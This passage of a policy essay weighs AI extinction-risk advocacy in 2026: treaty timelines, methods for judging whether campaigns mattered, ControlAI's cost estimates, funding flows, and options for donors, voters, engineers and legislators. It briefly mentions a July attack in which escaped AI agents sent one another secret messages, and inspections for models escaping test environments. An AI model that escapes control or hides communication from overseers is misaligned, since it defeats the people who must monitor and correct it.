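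Talks on autonomous weapons have been much slower. Governments discussed them at the UN for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a nonbinding agreement after five years, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Both countries have armies that could use these weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single country can delay an agreement.

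If the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 led to an international agreement, as the ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis did, the same intervals would give these dates.

| Precedent | Time taken | Same interval from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis to test ban | Under 10 months | May 2027 |
| Ozone hole to Montreal Protocol | 28 months | November 2028 |
| First ozone warning to Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 2039 |
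| First autonomous weapons talks to the start of drafting | 13 years | 2039 |

A treaty would have to be negotiated as quickly as the test ban to be ready before the danger point that Coxon expects in 2027 or 2028, and a ban on superintelligence is harder to negotiate. MIRI's proposed treaty depends on intrusive inspections, which the test ban avoided. CFCs were also easier to restrict, because they gave no country a military advantage and their manufacturers had something else to sell. Like CFCs, though, AI has few producers, and governments could pressure countries that refused to join by restricting their supply of chips.

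American support is the biggest thing missing. Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, where it needs a two-thirds majority, so at least 11 Republicans would normally have to support it. A less formal agreement could avoid the Senate but would still need the president's support. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so anyone who wants the United States to join a treaty before then has to change his mind.

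## Telling whether an action made a difference

A fall in the risk of extinction would be harder to recognise than a signed treaty on superintelligence, because extinction happens at most once. Suppose one theory is that campaigning cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and another is that it changed nothing. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second. If humanity survives, which is the only outcome anyone could observe afterwards, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should favour the first by only 51% to 49%.

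Campaigners therefore have to judge their work by things that happen much earlier, such as signatures and bills.

### From a meeting to a law in force

These earlier results fall into four levels. An activity is something the campaign does, and an output is what the campaign gets directly from it. An intermediate outcome is a step that someone with power over AI takes. The fourth level is a measure in force.

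| Level | Example | What it tells about extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | ControlAI's 160 or more British briefings | Almost nothing, since every politician could have said no |
| Output | 125 signatures on its statement | A little, since some politicians will put their names to the warning |
| Intermediate outcome | Sobel's bill, or OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | More, but others can block or undo the step |
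| Measure in force | California's SB 53 | The most, though someone still has to judge how much the law lowers the risk |

The earliest results of advocacy are the easiest to trace to a cause, but they are also the weakest evidence of a change in risk. ControlAI knows whether it met a politician, and if the politician signed straight afterwards, it can be fairly sure why. By the time a law is in force, hundreds of people may have worked on it, which makes any one group's contribution hard to identify.

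A result at one level often leads nowhere. Mondaq expected Sobel's bill to get little further than its next debate, due on 13 November.

An intermediate outcome can make the final goal harder to reach. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warn that a modest law often convinces politicians they have dealt with a problem and leaves campaigners too tired to push for more. An early win can also alert opponents. A weak audit law may therefore move a group that wants a ban further from its goal, even if the group counts the law as half a success.

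Laws also have to last. Teles and Schmitt contrast the American tax reform of 1986, which was gradually undone, with airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition. If a new president cancelled a pause in AI development after a year, safety researchers would have gained only that year.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a group briefs 100 lawmakers and 30 of them later support a bill. If 20 out of 100 similar lawmakers support it without a briefing, the effect is about 10 supporters, and a group that claims all 30 overstates its effect threefold. With 100 briefed and 100 unbriefed lawmakers, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

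A law has no comparison group, because Congress either passes it or doesn't. Shares of the credit for passing it also need not add up to 100%. If a bill needed the work of three groups, each group can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without it. If the work of any one group would have been enough, no single group made a difference, although the three together did.

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Both spent many years and a great deal of money building support. Congress passed the health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think dumb luck may be the main reason for the difference. Anyone who judged methods by results would have copied the health campaign and rejected the climate campaign, even though the two used much the same methods.

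"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" concludes that evaluating advocacy depends on political knowledge and judgement, and that funders should judge organisations over many years rather than single actions. Campaigners who expect the decisive moment in 2027 or 2028 can't wait that long. Practising evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field had more to draw on than randomised trials. Process tracing and contribution analysis, for example, suit one-off events.

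In process tracing, an investigator lists the steps by which a cause may have led to a result, then looks for the traces those steps would have left, such as emails, drafts and diary entries. Some evidence can rule out a cause, such as a record showing that the result came first. Other evidence comes close to proof, such as a campaigner's sentence copied into a bill. Not finding such a sentence would prove little, because the campaigner may have influenced the bill in other ways.

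Contribution analysis, which John Mayne developed around 2000, starts from a group's theory of change, the steps by which the group says its action will lower risk. An evaluator checks whether each step happened, looks for other explanations, and judges whether the group's account is still credible. This can support a claim that the group contributed to a result, but it does not measure how much.

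### Who caused the September 2026 bills

In September 2026, American and British politicians proposed bans on superintelligence within a week of each other. Coxon resigned from Anthropic at about the same time, but the dates rule out his warning as the cause of the bills.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sanders calls for a pause in AI development |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce a bill to stop new data centres |
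| 11 May | Sanders calls for a treaty to ban superintelligence |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces the British bill, and Coxon resigns |
| 11 September | Over 70 British parliamentarians have called for the ban |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |

Coxon's resignation did not cause the American announcement, which came five days earlier. It did not cause the British bill either. The day before he resigned, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had drafted the bill and that Sobel was about to propose it.

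Coxon's resignation may explain some of what followed. Common Dreams reported that Casar called the insiders' warnings an emergency and demanded hearings. Miotti points out that the 70 parliamentarians spoke up just three days after Coxon did. The Los Angeles Times reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill when it was introduced, though the announcement three weeks earlier had mentioned no such support. But even without the resignation, ControlAI had good reason to seek signatures in the week its bill appeared, and Sanders's office already expected to introduce the American bill within weeks, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

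The July attack is a stronger candidate. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the attack at length and quotes secret messages that the agents sent one another. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). In early September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov. But politicians put their best arguments for a bill in a press release, and those may not be the reasons they wrote the bill.

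Sanders had also reached his position before the attack. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, a May statement from his office, he asked Trump and Xi to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which he defined as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". His September post announcing the bill, quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), used the same definition. So the attack did not give him the idea, although it could have persuaded him to propose it as an American law.

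Someone probably convinced Sanders of the risk between December and May. In December, his main argument for a pause was that workers would lose their jobs, according to Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. In March, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* gave the purpose as "to ensure the safety of humanity". That spring he also held a panel of American and Chinese scientists at which Krueger said companies could develop superintelligence within five years, Responsible Statecraft reported. Yudkowsky and Soares's book seems to have convinced Casar.

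Without lobbying by ControlAI, there would probably have been no British bill on artificial superintelligence that month. ControlAI wrote the bill with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and Sobel has written about joining its coalition.

Its part in the American bill is less clear, because *TIME*'s phrase "consulted on" could mean anything from a phone call to several drafts. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) repeats a claim that the two bills share a design: a national ban, an authority that decides what counts as superintelligence, and a push for a treaty, though almost any plan for a ban would need those parts.

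The definitions are better evidence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the British bill, which defines superintelligence by its ability to threaten national security by disabling or evading human authorities. Sanders and Casar's early summary included a similar clause, about AI that could disempower humanity or undermine the American government. But it began with a comparison to human cognitive performance, which the British definition lacks. This fits a group that commented on someone else's text better than one that wrote the text.

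The coming election probably explains why the bill appeared that month. The bill could not pass before the midterms, but Sanders could still use it to influence the campaign. He said candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Possible 2028 presidential candidates were also publishing AI plans, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his the day before the bill appeared. Public anger about jobs and data centres gave Sanders an audience for tough AI policy, but it doesn't explain why he chose superintelligence, which few of the angry voters were worried about.

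The most likely explanation is that scientists and campaigners had convinced Sanders by May, the July attack led him to turn his position into a bill, and the election determined the bill's timing. The attack's role is the least certain part of this explanation.

Dated drafts of the bill from Sanders and Casar could show whether the attack that OpenAI disclosed in July prompted it, and how much ControlAI contributed. Members of Congress usually ask the legislative counsel, the lawyers who draft bills for each chamber, to prepare the text. If Sanders or Casar made that request before the disclosure, the attack did not prompt the bill. If whole clauses match the draft that ControlAI had been showing to congressional offices, ControlAI did much more than consult on the bill. Researchers can't demand these papers, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, but they could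 interview staff from both offices separately. They could ask each person when work on the bill began, and only then mention ControlAI or the attack.

### When a target spoils the measure

A number can stop being informative once people's jobs depend on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

An employee whose task is to collect more signatures from lawmakers, for example, has good reason to approach the friendliest politicians first, to prefer peers to ministers, and to want a milder statement. These choices would produce more signatures without bringing a ban any closer. The employee could make them without being dishonest, or even being aware of it.

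ControlAI answers that it moves on to harder targets, from signatures to public declarations and then to bills. This is sensible, because a bill takes a politician more effort than a signature. But people can chase the new targets in the same way, for example if a lawmaker mentions extinction in a speech that nobody hears or introduces a bill purely for attention. Changing targets also makes it hard to compare one year with the next, and a group could switch whenever an old number stopped growing.

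ControlAI could check whether signing its statement predicted further help from a politician. It had 93 signatories at Westminster in May, and over 70 parliamentarians asked for the ban in September. If most of those 70 had already signed by May, signing was a good sign that a politician would later do something harder; if not, it was a poor guide to who would help. A group can also keep one measure that no employee is rewarded for, such as asking a random sample of signatories six months later to explain what they signed.

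### Tests that a group could run now

If ControlAI raises enough money to brief every member of Congress, it could choose the order at random. It would invite half of the 435 House offices first, count how many members in each half support a particular bill, and then invite the rest. The offices invited later would serve as a comparison group, as in the lobbying experiments on state legislators.

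The House is barely large enough for this experiment. If about a quarter of members support the bill, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves is around 8 percentage points. If a briefing raises support by 10 points but only half the invited offices accept, the difference would be 5 points, which is too small to detect. Leaving out the offices that refused would not help, because those that accept are probably friendlier to the bill already. Offices also talk to one another, so some in the second half would hear the argument before their own briefing. A group might reasonably exempt a few committee chairs from the random draw, since reaching them late could do more harm than the experiment is worth.

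Publishing forecasts in advance is much cheaper. ControlAI gives itself about a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. It admits that these figures are mostly gut feeling. Failure would not prove the 10% estimate wrong, since it implies that failure is likely. Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. Early in 2027, a group could publish its estimate of the chance that a ban bill gets 20 House sponsors by the summer, or that a Republican joins them. If it gives ten such events a 70% chance each, about seven should happen.

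An advocacy group could base its forecasts on a framework such as the one in *Assessing Advocacy*, from Stanford Social Innovation Review, which rates a campaign's prospects on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. Accurate forecasts would still show only that the group understands politics, not that it influenced events. The group could publish two forecasts for each event, one with its campaign and one without, but it could check only the one that matched what it went on to do. It could also improve its record by choosing easy predictions, and publishing them would show opponents where it expected to win.

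A group that can afford to campaign in only some places could pair up similar congressional districts and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the advertising. The coin toss would vary the campaign by chance, as rain varies turnout in studies of protests. If the group has already chosen its districts, it can compare the change in support there with the change elsewhere. Suppose support among members of Congress rises from 20% to 35% in the campaign districts and from 10% to 18% in the others. The campaign districts gained 15 points and the others 8, so the estimated effect is 7 points.

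That estimate assumes that support would otherwise have grown equally in both groups, which is doubtful if campaigners picked places where people were already worried. Online advertisements and news also cross district lines. A result may soon go out of date, because opponents adapt and offices get used to a tactic, as they did to mass emails and, according to Teles and Schmitt, to floods of phone calls. The method also can't measure the effect of a campaign to change the president's mind, because there is no second president to use as a comparison.

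Outsiders can check claims that no experiment covers. A comparison of ControlAI with other British campaigns, written by lgonza and a co-author, is better than most fundraising material, but it is far from independent because of their ties to ControlAI. They also plan to study volunteers and other organisations that use ControlAI's method, which could show whether the method works without ControlAI's own staff.

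A funder could run a stricter check by hiring an evaluator with no ties to the group and agreeing in advance to publish the findings. The evaluator would need the full list of politicians the group had contacted, including those who refused a meeting, and could ask a random sample of them what had changed their minds. Some would not remember, and most would be reluctant to admit that a lobbyist had written their speech. The check could also damage the group's work, because an office that expected its emails to be published might stop replying to the group.

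## Choosing between actions when time is short

Collective Action for Existential Safety, an initiative of a new American nonprofit, lists more than 80 things that individuals, organisations and nations can do to help humanity survive AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Its suggestions for individuals include speaking out, donating, volunteering and changing career. Nobody can do everything on the list, and if Coxon's dates are right, there is no time to try the actions one after another and keep the ones that work. People therefore have to choose using rough estimates of how much each action would lower the risk.

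### A formula for comparing actions

A simple way to make such an estimate is to multiply four numbers and subtract a fifth:

risk removed = R × Δp × e × t − b

- R is the probability that AI causes human extinction during the period in question if nobody adopts the measure.
- Δp ("delta p") is how much the action raises the chance that governments or companies adopt the measure.
- e is the share of the risk that the measure would remove if someone enforced it.
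- t is the chance that the measure takes effect before the danger arrives.
- b is the risk that the action adds by backfiring, for example by starting a race or by replacing a strong law with a weak one.

Because the formula multiplies the first four numbers, one very low number makes the result low. A ban that would remove all the risk but has a 1% chance of arriving in time is worth no more than an equally winnable safety rule that would remove 2% of the risk and has a 50% chance of arriving in time. Some actions on the list score zero. Personal preparation, for example, might help a family through a disaster but doesn't make anyone more likely to adopt a safety measure.

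A high R makes every useful action more valuable by the same proportion, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Yet people who fear extinction sometimes argue from R alone. One supporter of ControlAI multiplied a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe by the world's annual output of $111 trillion, and concluded that spending at least $1.1 trillion on prevention would be rational. That would follow only if the money could remove the whole risk.

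### ControlAI's estimate of its own chances

ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* gives figures that can be used in the formula: about a 10% chance of an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. Each percentage point therefore costs an average of $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year for the other $450 million. A donor who believed both figures should be much keener to help fund the first $50 million than the rest.

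Those costs are right only if one year's budget is enough. ControlAI hopes to win within "the next few years", and three years of spending would triple the cost of each point.

Suppose the risk of extinction (R) is 10%, a ban would certainly arrive in time and halve that risk, and nothing would backfire. The table shows what $50 million would achieve if ControlAI's 10% estimate were right, ten times too high or a hundred times too high. The last column gives the cost per expected life saved, counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive.

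| Added chance of a ban | Extinction risk removed | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 percentage points | $1.20 |
| 1% | 0.05 percentage points | $12 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 percentage points | $120 |

Charities that prevent malaria spend several thousand dollars for each life they save, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. On these assumptions, ControlAI looks cheap by comparison even if it has overestimated its chances a hundredfold. This helps explain why objections to the 10% figure don't much worry ControlAI's supporters.

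But the result in the bottom row depends heavily on the chance that the campaign backfires. If the campaign also had a one in 1,000 chance of raising the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, perhaps by persuading a government to start a secret programme, the expected harm would be 0.005 points and would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can reliably estimate a chance that small. So the case for an action that depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is weak unless there is also good reason to think the action won't do harm.

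### The objections to the 10% figure

ControlAI originally put the 10% figure in its plan's title. Some readers objected that the plan gave no reason to forecast 30% for the larger budget rather than 3% or 0.003%. One asked for evidence of forecasting skill, such as annual reports showing that the group usually predicted its own costs and results correctly. Another answered that being good at forecasting doesn't make someone good at running a nonprofit. That is true, but ControlAI was asking donors to rely on its forecast.

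The people who wrote the plan replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached nearly the same figures. One had listed the main barriers and estimated the chance of getting past each. He then worried that he could make the answer as low as he liked by adding more barriers, so he used an intuitive estimate instead, which was by then lower than it would have been before the exercise. They argued that any model of something as unpredictable as public opinion ultimately depends on guesses. They also changed the title.

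Two colleagues who share a theory of politics may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. The six barriers that ControlAI names are more useful. They include keeping a good internal culture while growing very fast, making the subject one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries, and getting a ban that either includes China or is strong enough to deter it.

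To have a 10% chance overall, ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68% of passing each barrier, given that it had passed the earlier ones. An average of 50% would make the overall chance 1.6%, and an average of 30% would make it less than 0.1%. Most voters still care more about other issues, and Trump opposes global controls. For the next two years, an estimate closer to 1% than 10% seems easier to defend.

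The plan also lacks a baseline. ControlAI estimates the chance that a ban happens, while Δp is the part of that chance that ControlAI's work adds. If governments had a 4% chance of agreeing to a ban anyway, perhaps after another attack like the one on Hugging Face, a total of 10% would mean that ControlAI had added 6 points. When lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, they concluded that funding its outreach is probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction risk seriously. Their comparison provides a baseline for recruiting politicians, but not for winning a treaty, which is much harder.

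Assuming that the ban would remove only half the risk counts some of the same doubts twice, because ControlAI's sixth barrier already requires a ban that major powers try to enforce, or one backed by a coalition able to deter everyone else. Someone who accepted the 10% could reasonably raise e to 0.9, and the first budget would then remove 0.9 points of risk.

### Why there is no reliable ranking

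In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had compared AI safety charities by how much risk they removed per dollar. Michael Dickens, who combined the studies of protests, answered that nobody had done so with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Anyone who tried would have to make up some of the numbers, readers would disagree about them, and different numbers would produce a completely different ranking.

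Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, added that such estimates go out of date quickly. Some of GiveWell's evidence took longer to produce than most of the AI safety field has existed, whereas a group that works with one political party can lose most of its value after one election. Austin Chen of Manifund said there is also a social obstacle, because people in a small field hesitate to criticise one another in public and the largest funders gain little by publishing their analyses.

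Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested stating a set of beliefs, then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. This seems the most sensible approach because it separates disagreements about AI from disagreements about charities.

### What neglected work can offer

When donors lack good estimates, many look for neglected work, meaning work that few other people fund or do. The first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities, so an extra dollar or employee should usually achieve more on a neglected problem.

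Dickens used this idea in a 2025 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The review covered 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations. According to a summary of the review, spending on getting safety ideas adopted, through lobbying, drafting laws and public communication, was less than 10% of spending on research. Two of his four favourite projects were talking to policymakers about extinction risk and writing legislation for them. The other two were about making advanced AI good for animals.

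Dickens also thought that the field had too little work that would produce results soon. Ideally, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years agreeing on good policies before anyone campaigned for them, but he saw a 25% to 75% chance that AI would radically transform society within five years. Drafting bills appealed to him because a busy politician can sponsor a finished bill much more easily than write one.

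He spent three months on the review, had no background in policy and warned that he had spent only an hour on some topics. His figure of three governance researchers for every advocate came from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, so it doesn't independently confirm what the center's former employee said about funding.

Work can also be neglected because it seldom succeeds. Dickens cites *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book that found that most factors did not predict whether lobbying succeeded. One of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. This finding counts against ControlAI's belief that recent graduates with a good routine can do the job, at least in Washington.

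Part of the review is out of date. Few people were writing bills about extinction risk in 2025, but by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed licences, government evaluators, limits on growth and a ban. Drafting another bill would probably add less now than finding Republican sponsors for the existing bills.

### Where the money goes in 2026

Funding has also grown. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks the other large funders, though many of its figures are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another.

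Campaigning has more money too. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios.

| Main use | Funder or group | 2025 | 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and building the field | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
| Protection against AI harms, including model safety | OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million expected | Manifund |
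| Research, policy and training | Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million expected | Manifund |
| Mixed, including efforts to restrict AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Manifund |
| Public education and elections | Public First Action | Founded late in the year | Over $80 million raised in total by June | Axios |

Some advocacy is no longer short of money. Public First campaigns for safeguards, but groups that want a pause or a ban, such as PauseAI, remain small. The formula applies to a particular measure, so a donor has to ask how neglected the campaign for that measure is.

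The gap may widen. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets from Anthropic and OpenAI's stock market listings. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, nearly $40 billion would go to all causes annually. Much of the money would come from people who made their fortunes at AI companies, and they may be more willing to fund research than a campaign to ban what those companies are trying to build.

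### Tax deductions and lobbying

Some advocates urge donors to support 501(c)(4) groups, even though the donations aren't tax-deductible. By their count, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) group working on AI safety spent $310,000. Private foundations, which supply much of the field's money, mostly can't pay for lobbying, so individual donors are unusually important to these groups.

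Donors can generally deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) research charity but not gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, which complicates the comparison. Since 2026, gifts up to 0.5% of income have earned no deduction, so an American with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to the charity can deduct all but the first $25,000. Deducting $975,000 saves 35% of that amount, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could give $658,750 to the lobbying group at the same personal cost, so the group would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much with each dollar to be the better choice.

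The deduction may not matter for small gifts. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 in total gets no deduction, because the total doesn't exceed 0.5% of their income. State taxes and gifts of shares change this calculation.

A donor can also support advocacy and keep the tax deduction, because PauseAI US and MIRI both campaign as 501(c)(3) charities. Dickens planned to give PauseAI US $40,000 at the end of 2025, partly because few other groups were organising letters to Congress about extinction risk. He didn't expect a pause campaign to succeed, but thought every other plan he knew of was worse.

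### The case for paying for research

Coefficient Giving also expects that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, but it has put most of its money into research and training. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money given now is worth more than money given in two years. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also has a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives that soon, which partly answers Dickens's complaint that the field plans for distant dates.

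Research can also prepare for regulation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it trained. Early funding also meant that investigators were available when OpenAI needed an analysis of the Hugging Face attack. One of the two groups it asked was Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped to start years earlier.

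The case for research is strong, but it is less clear that research needs a new donor's money. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a skilled person who joins the field may add more than another donation would. An engineer might therefore choose research while a donor with the same beliefs about AI chooses advocacy.

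### How three beliefs change the ranking

People who agree about the evidence can still rank actions differently because they disagree about how many years are left, whether researchers can solve alignment in time, and whether governments could enforce a ban. Suppose a donor can spend the same sum on alignment research, a campaign for a law with government evaluators and growth limits, or a campaign for an international ban. The numbers below are invented and only meant to show the pattern.

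| Use of the money | Added chance of success (Δp) | Share of risk removed (e) | Chance of arriving in time (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research that companies adopt | 5% | 40% if alignment is solvable, 5% if not | 50% with two years left, 90% with ten |
| Law with evaluators and growth limits | 5% | 30% if alignment is solvable, 10% if not | 20% with two years left, 90% with ten |
| International ban | 1% | 90% if governments can enforce it, 10% if not | 10% with two years left, 80% with ten |

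With R at 10% and no backfire, the formula gives these results, in percentage points of risk removed.

| Beliefs | Research | Law | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, alignment solvable, ban enforceable | **0.100** | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Ten years, alignment solvable, ban enforceable | **0.180** | 0.135 | 0.072 |
| Two years, alignment not solvable, ban enforceable | **0.013** | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Ten years, alignment not solvable, ban enforceable | 0.023 | 0.045 | **0.072** |
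| Ten years, alignment not solvable, ban not enforceable | 0.023 | **0.045** | 0.008 |

With ten years left, the ban moves from last to first in the ranking if alignment can't be solved, because research and ordinary regulation then remove little of the risk. If governments can't enforce the ban, it ranks last again. With two years left and no solution to alignment, all three options do badly and the choice among them hardly matters.

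The extinction risk, R, would be higher where alignment can't be solved. This doesn't affect the ranking within a row, since R multiplies every figure in it, but it can change which action has the highest average across rows, which matters to someone who doesn't know which row is true. If all five rows are equally likely and R is always 10%, research has the highest average. If R is instead 5% where alignment is solvable and 50% where it isn't, the law comes first and the ban second, because the most dangerous cases count for more.

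MIRI's researchers hold roughly the beliefs that favour a ban. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four futures and consider only one acceptably safe, in which countries build a shared "off switch" and halt dangerous development. In the other three, one country takes control of AI development worldwide, governments regulate lightly, or rivals threaten sabotage to hold back each other's AI development.

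They also want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work before deciding to use it. Building this ability makes sense under a wider range of beliefs than a ban does. A government that can find the chips and stop a training run could enforce a ban, a growth limit or an emergency order, and it doesn't have to settle the argument about alignment first.

### A donor

A donor with $1 million could fill a funding gap at a group that wants a ban or a strong law, or pay for research that a large funder has overlooked. Before giving, the donor should ask what the group would do with the extra money and what it would cut without it. If another funder would have paid anyway, the gift mainly frees that funder's money for something else.

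Small donors have fewer options, partly because ControlAI has said it accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. A gift of $10,000 would be a noticeable part of PauseAI's budget but only a hundred-thousandth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Manifund lets people give directly to individual projects, which suits donors who know a researcher or organiser well enough to judge them.

Before the midterms, one adviser in the field estimated that donations to politicians and political committees did about five times as much good as donations to the best 501(c)(4) groups. That estimate is no longer a reliable guide for a donor who expects the danger by 2028, because voters have already chosen the next Congress. Lobbying the members who take office in January looks better for that donor than campaign donations.

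### A voter with two hours a month

Someone who volunteers two hours a month will have given about 50 hours by the end of 2028. PauseAI's *Get Involved* sorts actions by the time they take. Signing a petition takes five minutes, and someone with an hour can write to a representative or talk to a friend about the risk. ControlAI says that about 2,000 of its supporters are willing to give five minutes a week. That adds up to the working time of four full-time employees, but five minutes is too short for any one supporter to prepare for a meeting.

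British evidence suggests that emails to politicians are less effective than PauseAI's *Take action* claims when it calls them "completely overpowered". Supporters sent 1,000 or more emails for each politician's signature they won, which amounts to over 80 hours of work if each email took five minutes. A voter would probably do better to make fewer, more personal contacts. They could write to a member of Congress in their own words one month, asking the member to sponsor a named bill, follow up by phone the next month, and visit the member's local office with two or three neighbours in the third.

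A safety bill needs Republican votes, so a constituent's letter to an undecided Republican is worth more than one to a senator who already supports the bill. Voters represented only by committed supporters could instead help friends in other states write their own letters.

MIRI's *Take Action* recommends communication that reaches many people, and suggests that a podcast heard by hundreds may be a better use of time than a private conversation. This is good advice for someone with an audience, but a conversation with a legislator is an exception, because a legislator can introduce a bill. MIRI also warns against partisan language and against reasoning that "something must be done, and this is something, so this must be done". A voter who shares an angry post about Republicans may feel useful while making it harder to find a Republican sponsor for a bill.

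### An engineer

Engineers' time is scarcer than money in this field, so an engineer can do far more by changing jobs than by donating. If alignment seems solvable and only a few years are left, the obvious choice is to work on monitoring or containment, either at a frontier AI company or an outside evaluator.

Coefficient thinks many people at frontier companies could do more by starting their own organisations. Its Project Tailwind offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on how far their project has developed. But starting an organisation takes time, so someone who expects the danger within two years may be more useful joining a team that already works well. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and decides in about 12 days on average.

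An engineer who thinks alignment won't be solved in time could work on verification instead, especially on tools for checking chips remotely. Inspectors still lack these tools, and few campaigners can build them.

Staff who stay at a frontier company can try to open it to inspection by its rivals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier companies check one another, under independent supervision, for leaks and for ways a model might escape its test environment. The companies would have to trust competitors with sensitive information, but they could start without waiting for Congress.

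A more ambitious idea, which Dickens credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, is for leading AI scientists to agree among themselves not to build dangerously advanced systems. Biologists did something similar at the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they agreed to hold off on the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers have far more money at stake than those biologists did, and their employers could replace some of those who refused. But many AI researchers signed July's letter on slowing down, so an organiser would already know whom to approach.

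### A legislator

A legislator can act on the risk directly, so their Δp is far larger than a voter's, though it varies a lot between legislators. The first Republican senator to sponsor a safety bill would make it easier for others to follow, while one more Democratic sponsor in the House would add very little.

A congressional hearing may be the fastest useful step. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will chair the committees and can summon witnesses without Republican votes. They could question OpenAI and Anthropic staff under oath about the models that some employees consider too dangerous to release. A hearing doesn't restrain anyone by itself, but it could give undecided members evidence they can't get from a briefing.

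A legislator who expects the danger soon should care more about when a bill takes effect than about how complete it is. The SAFE AI Act would be much more valuable if its main protections began six months after passage rather than 18. Funding the government's testing office could help even sooner, because almost every proposal depends on the office's staff.

A legislator who wants a ban also has to decide whether to vote for something weaker. Dickens looked briefly at past regulation and thought that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not, though he also found cases where they didn't. Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest law can end the pressure for a better one, which matters more when there may be no time to pass a second. A reasonable compromise is to support a weaker bill if it lets states go further and gives officials emergency powers immediately, and to oppose it if it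 overrides stronger state laws.
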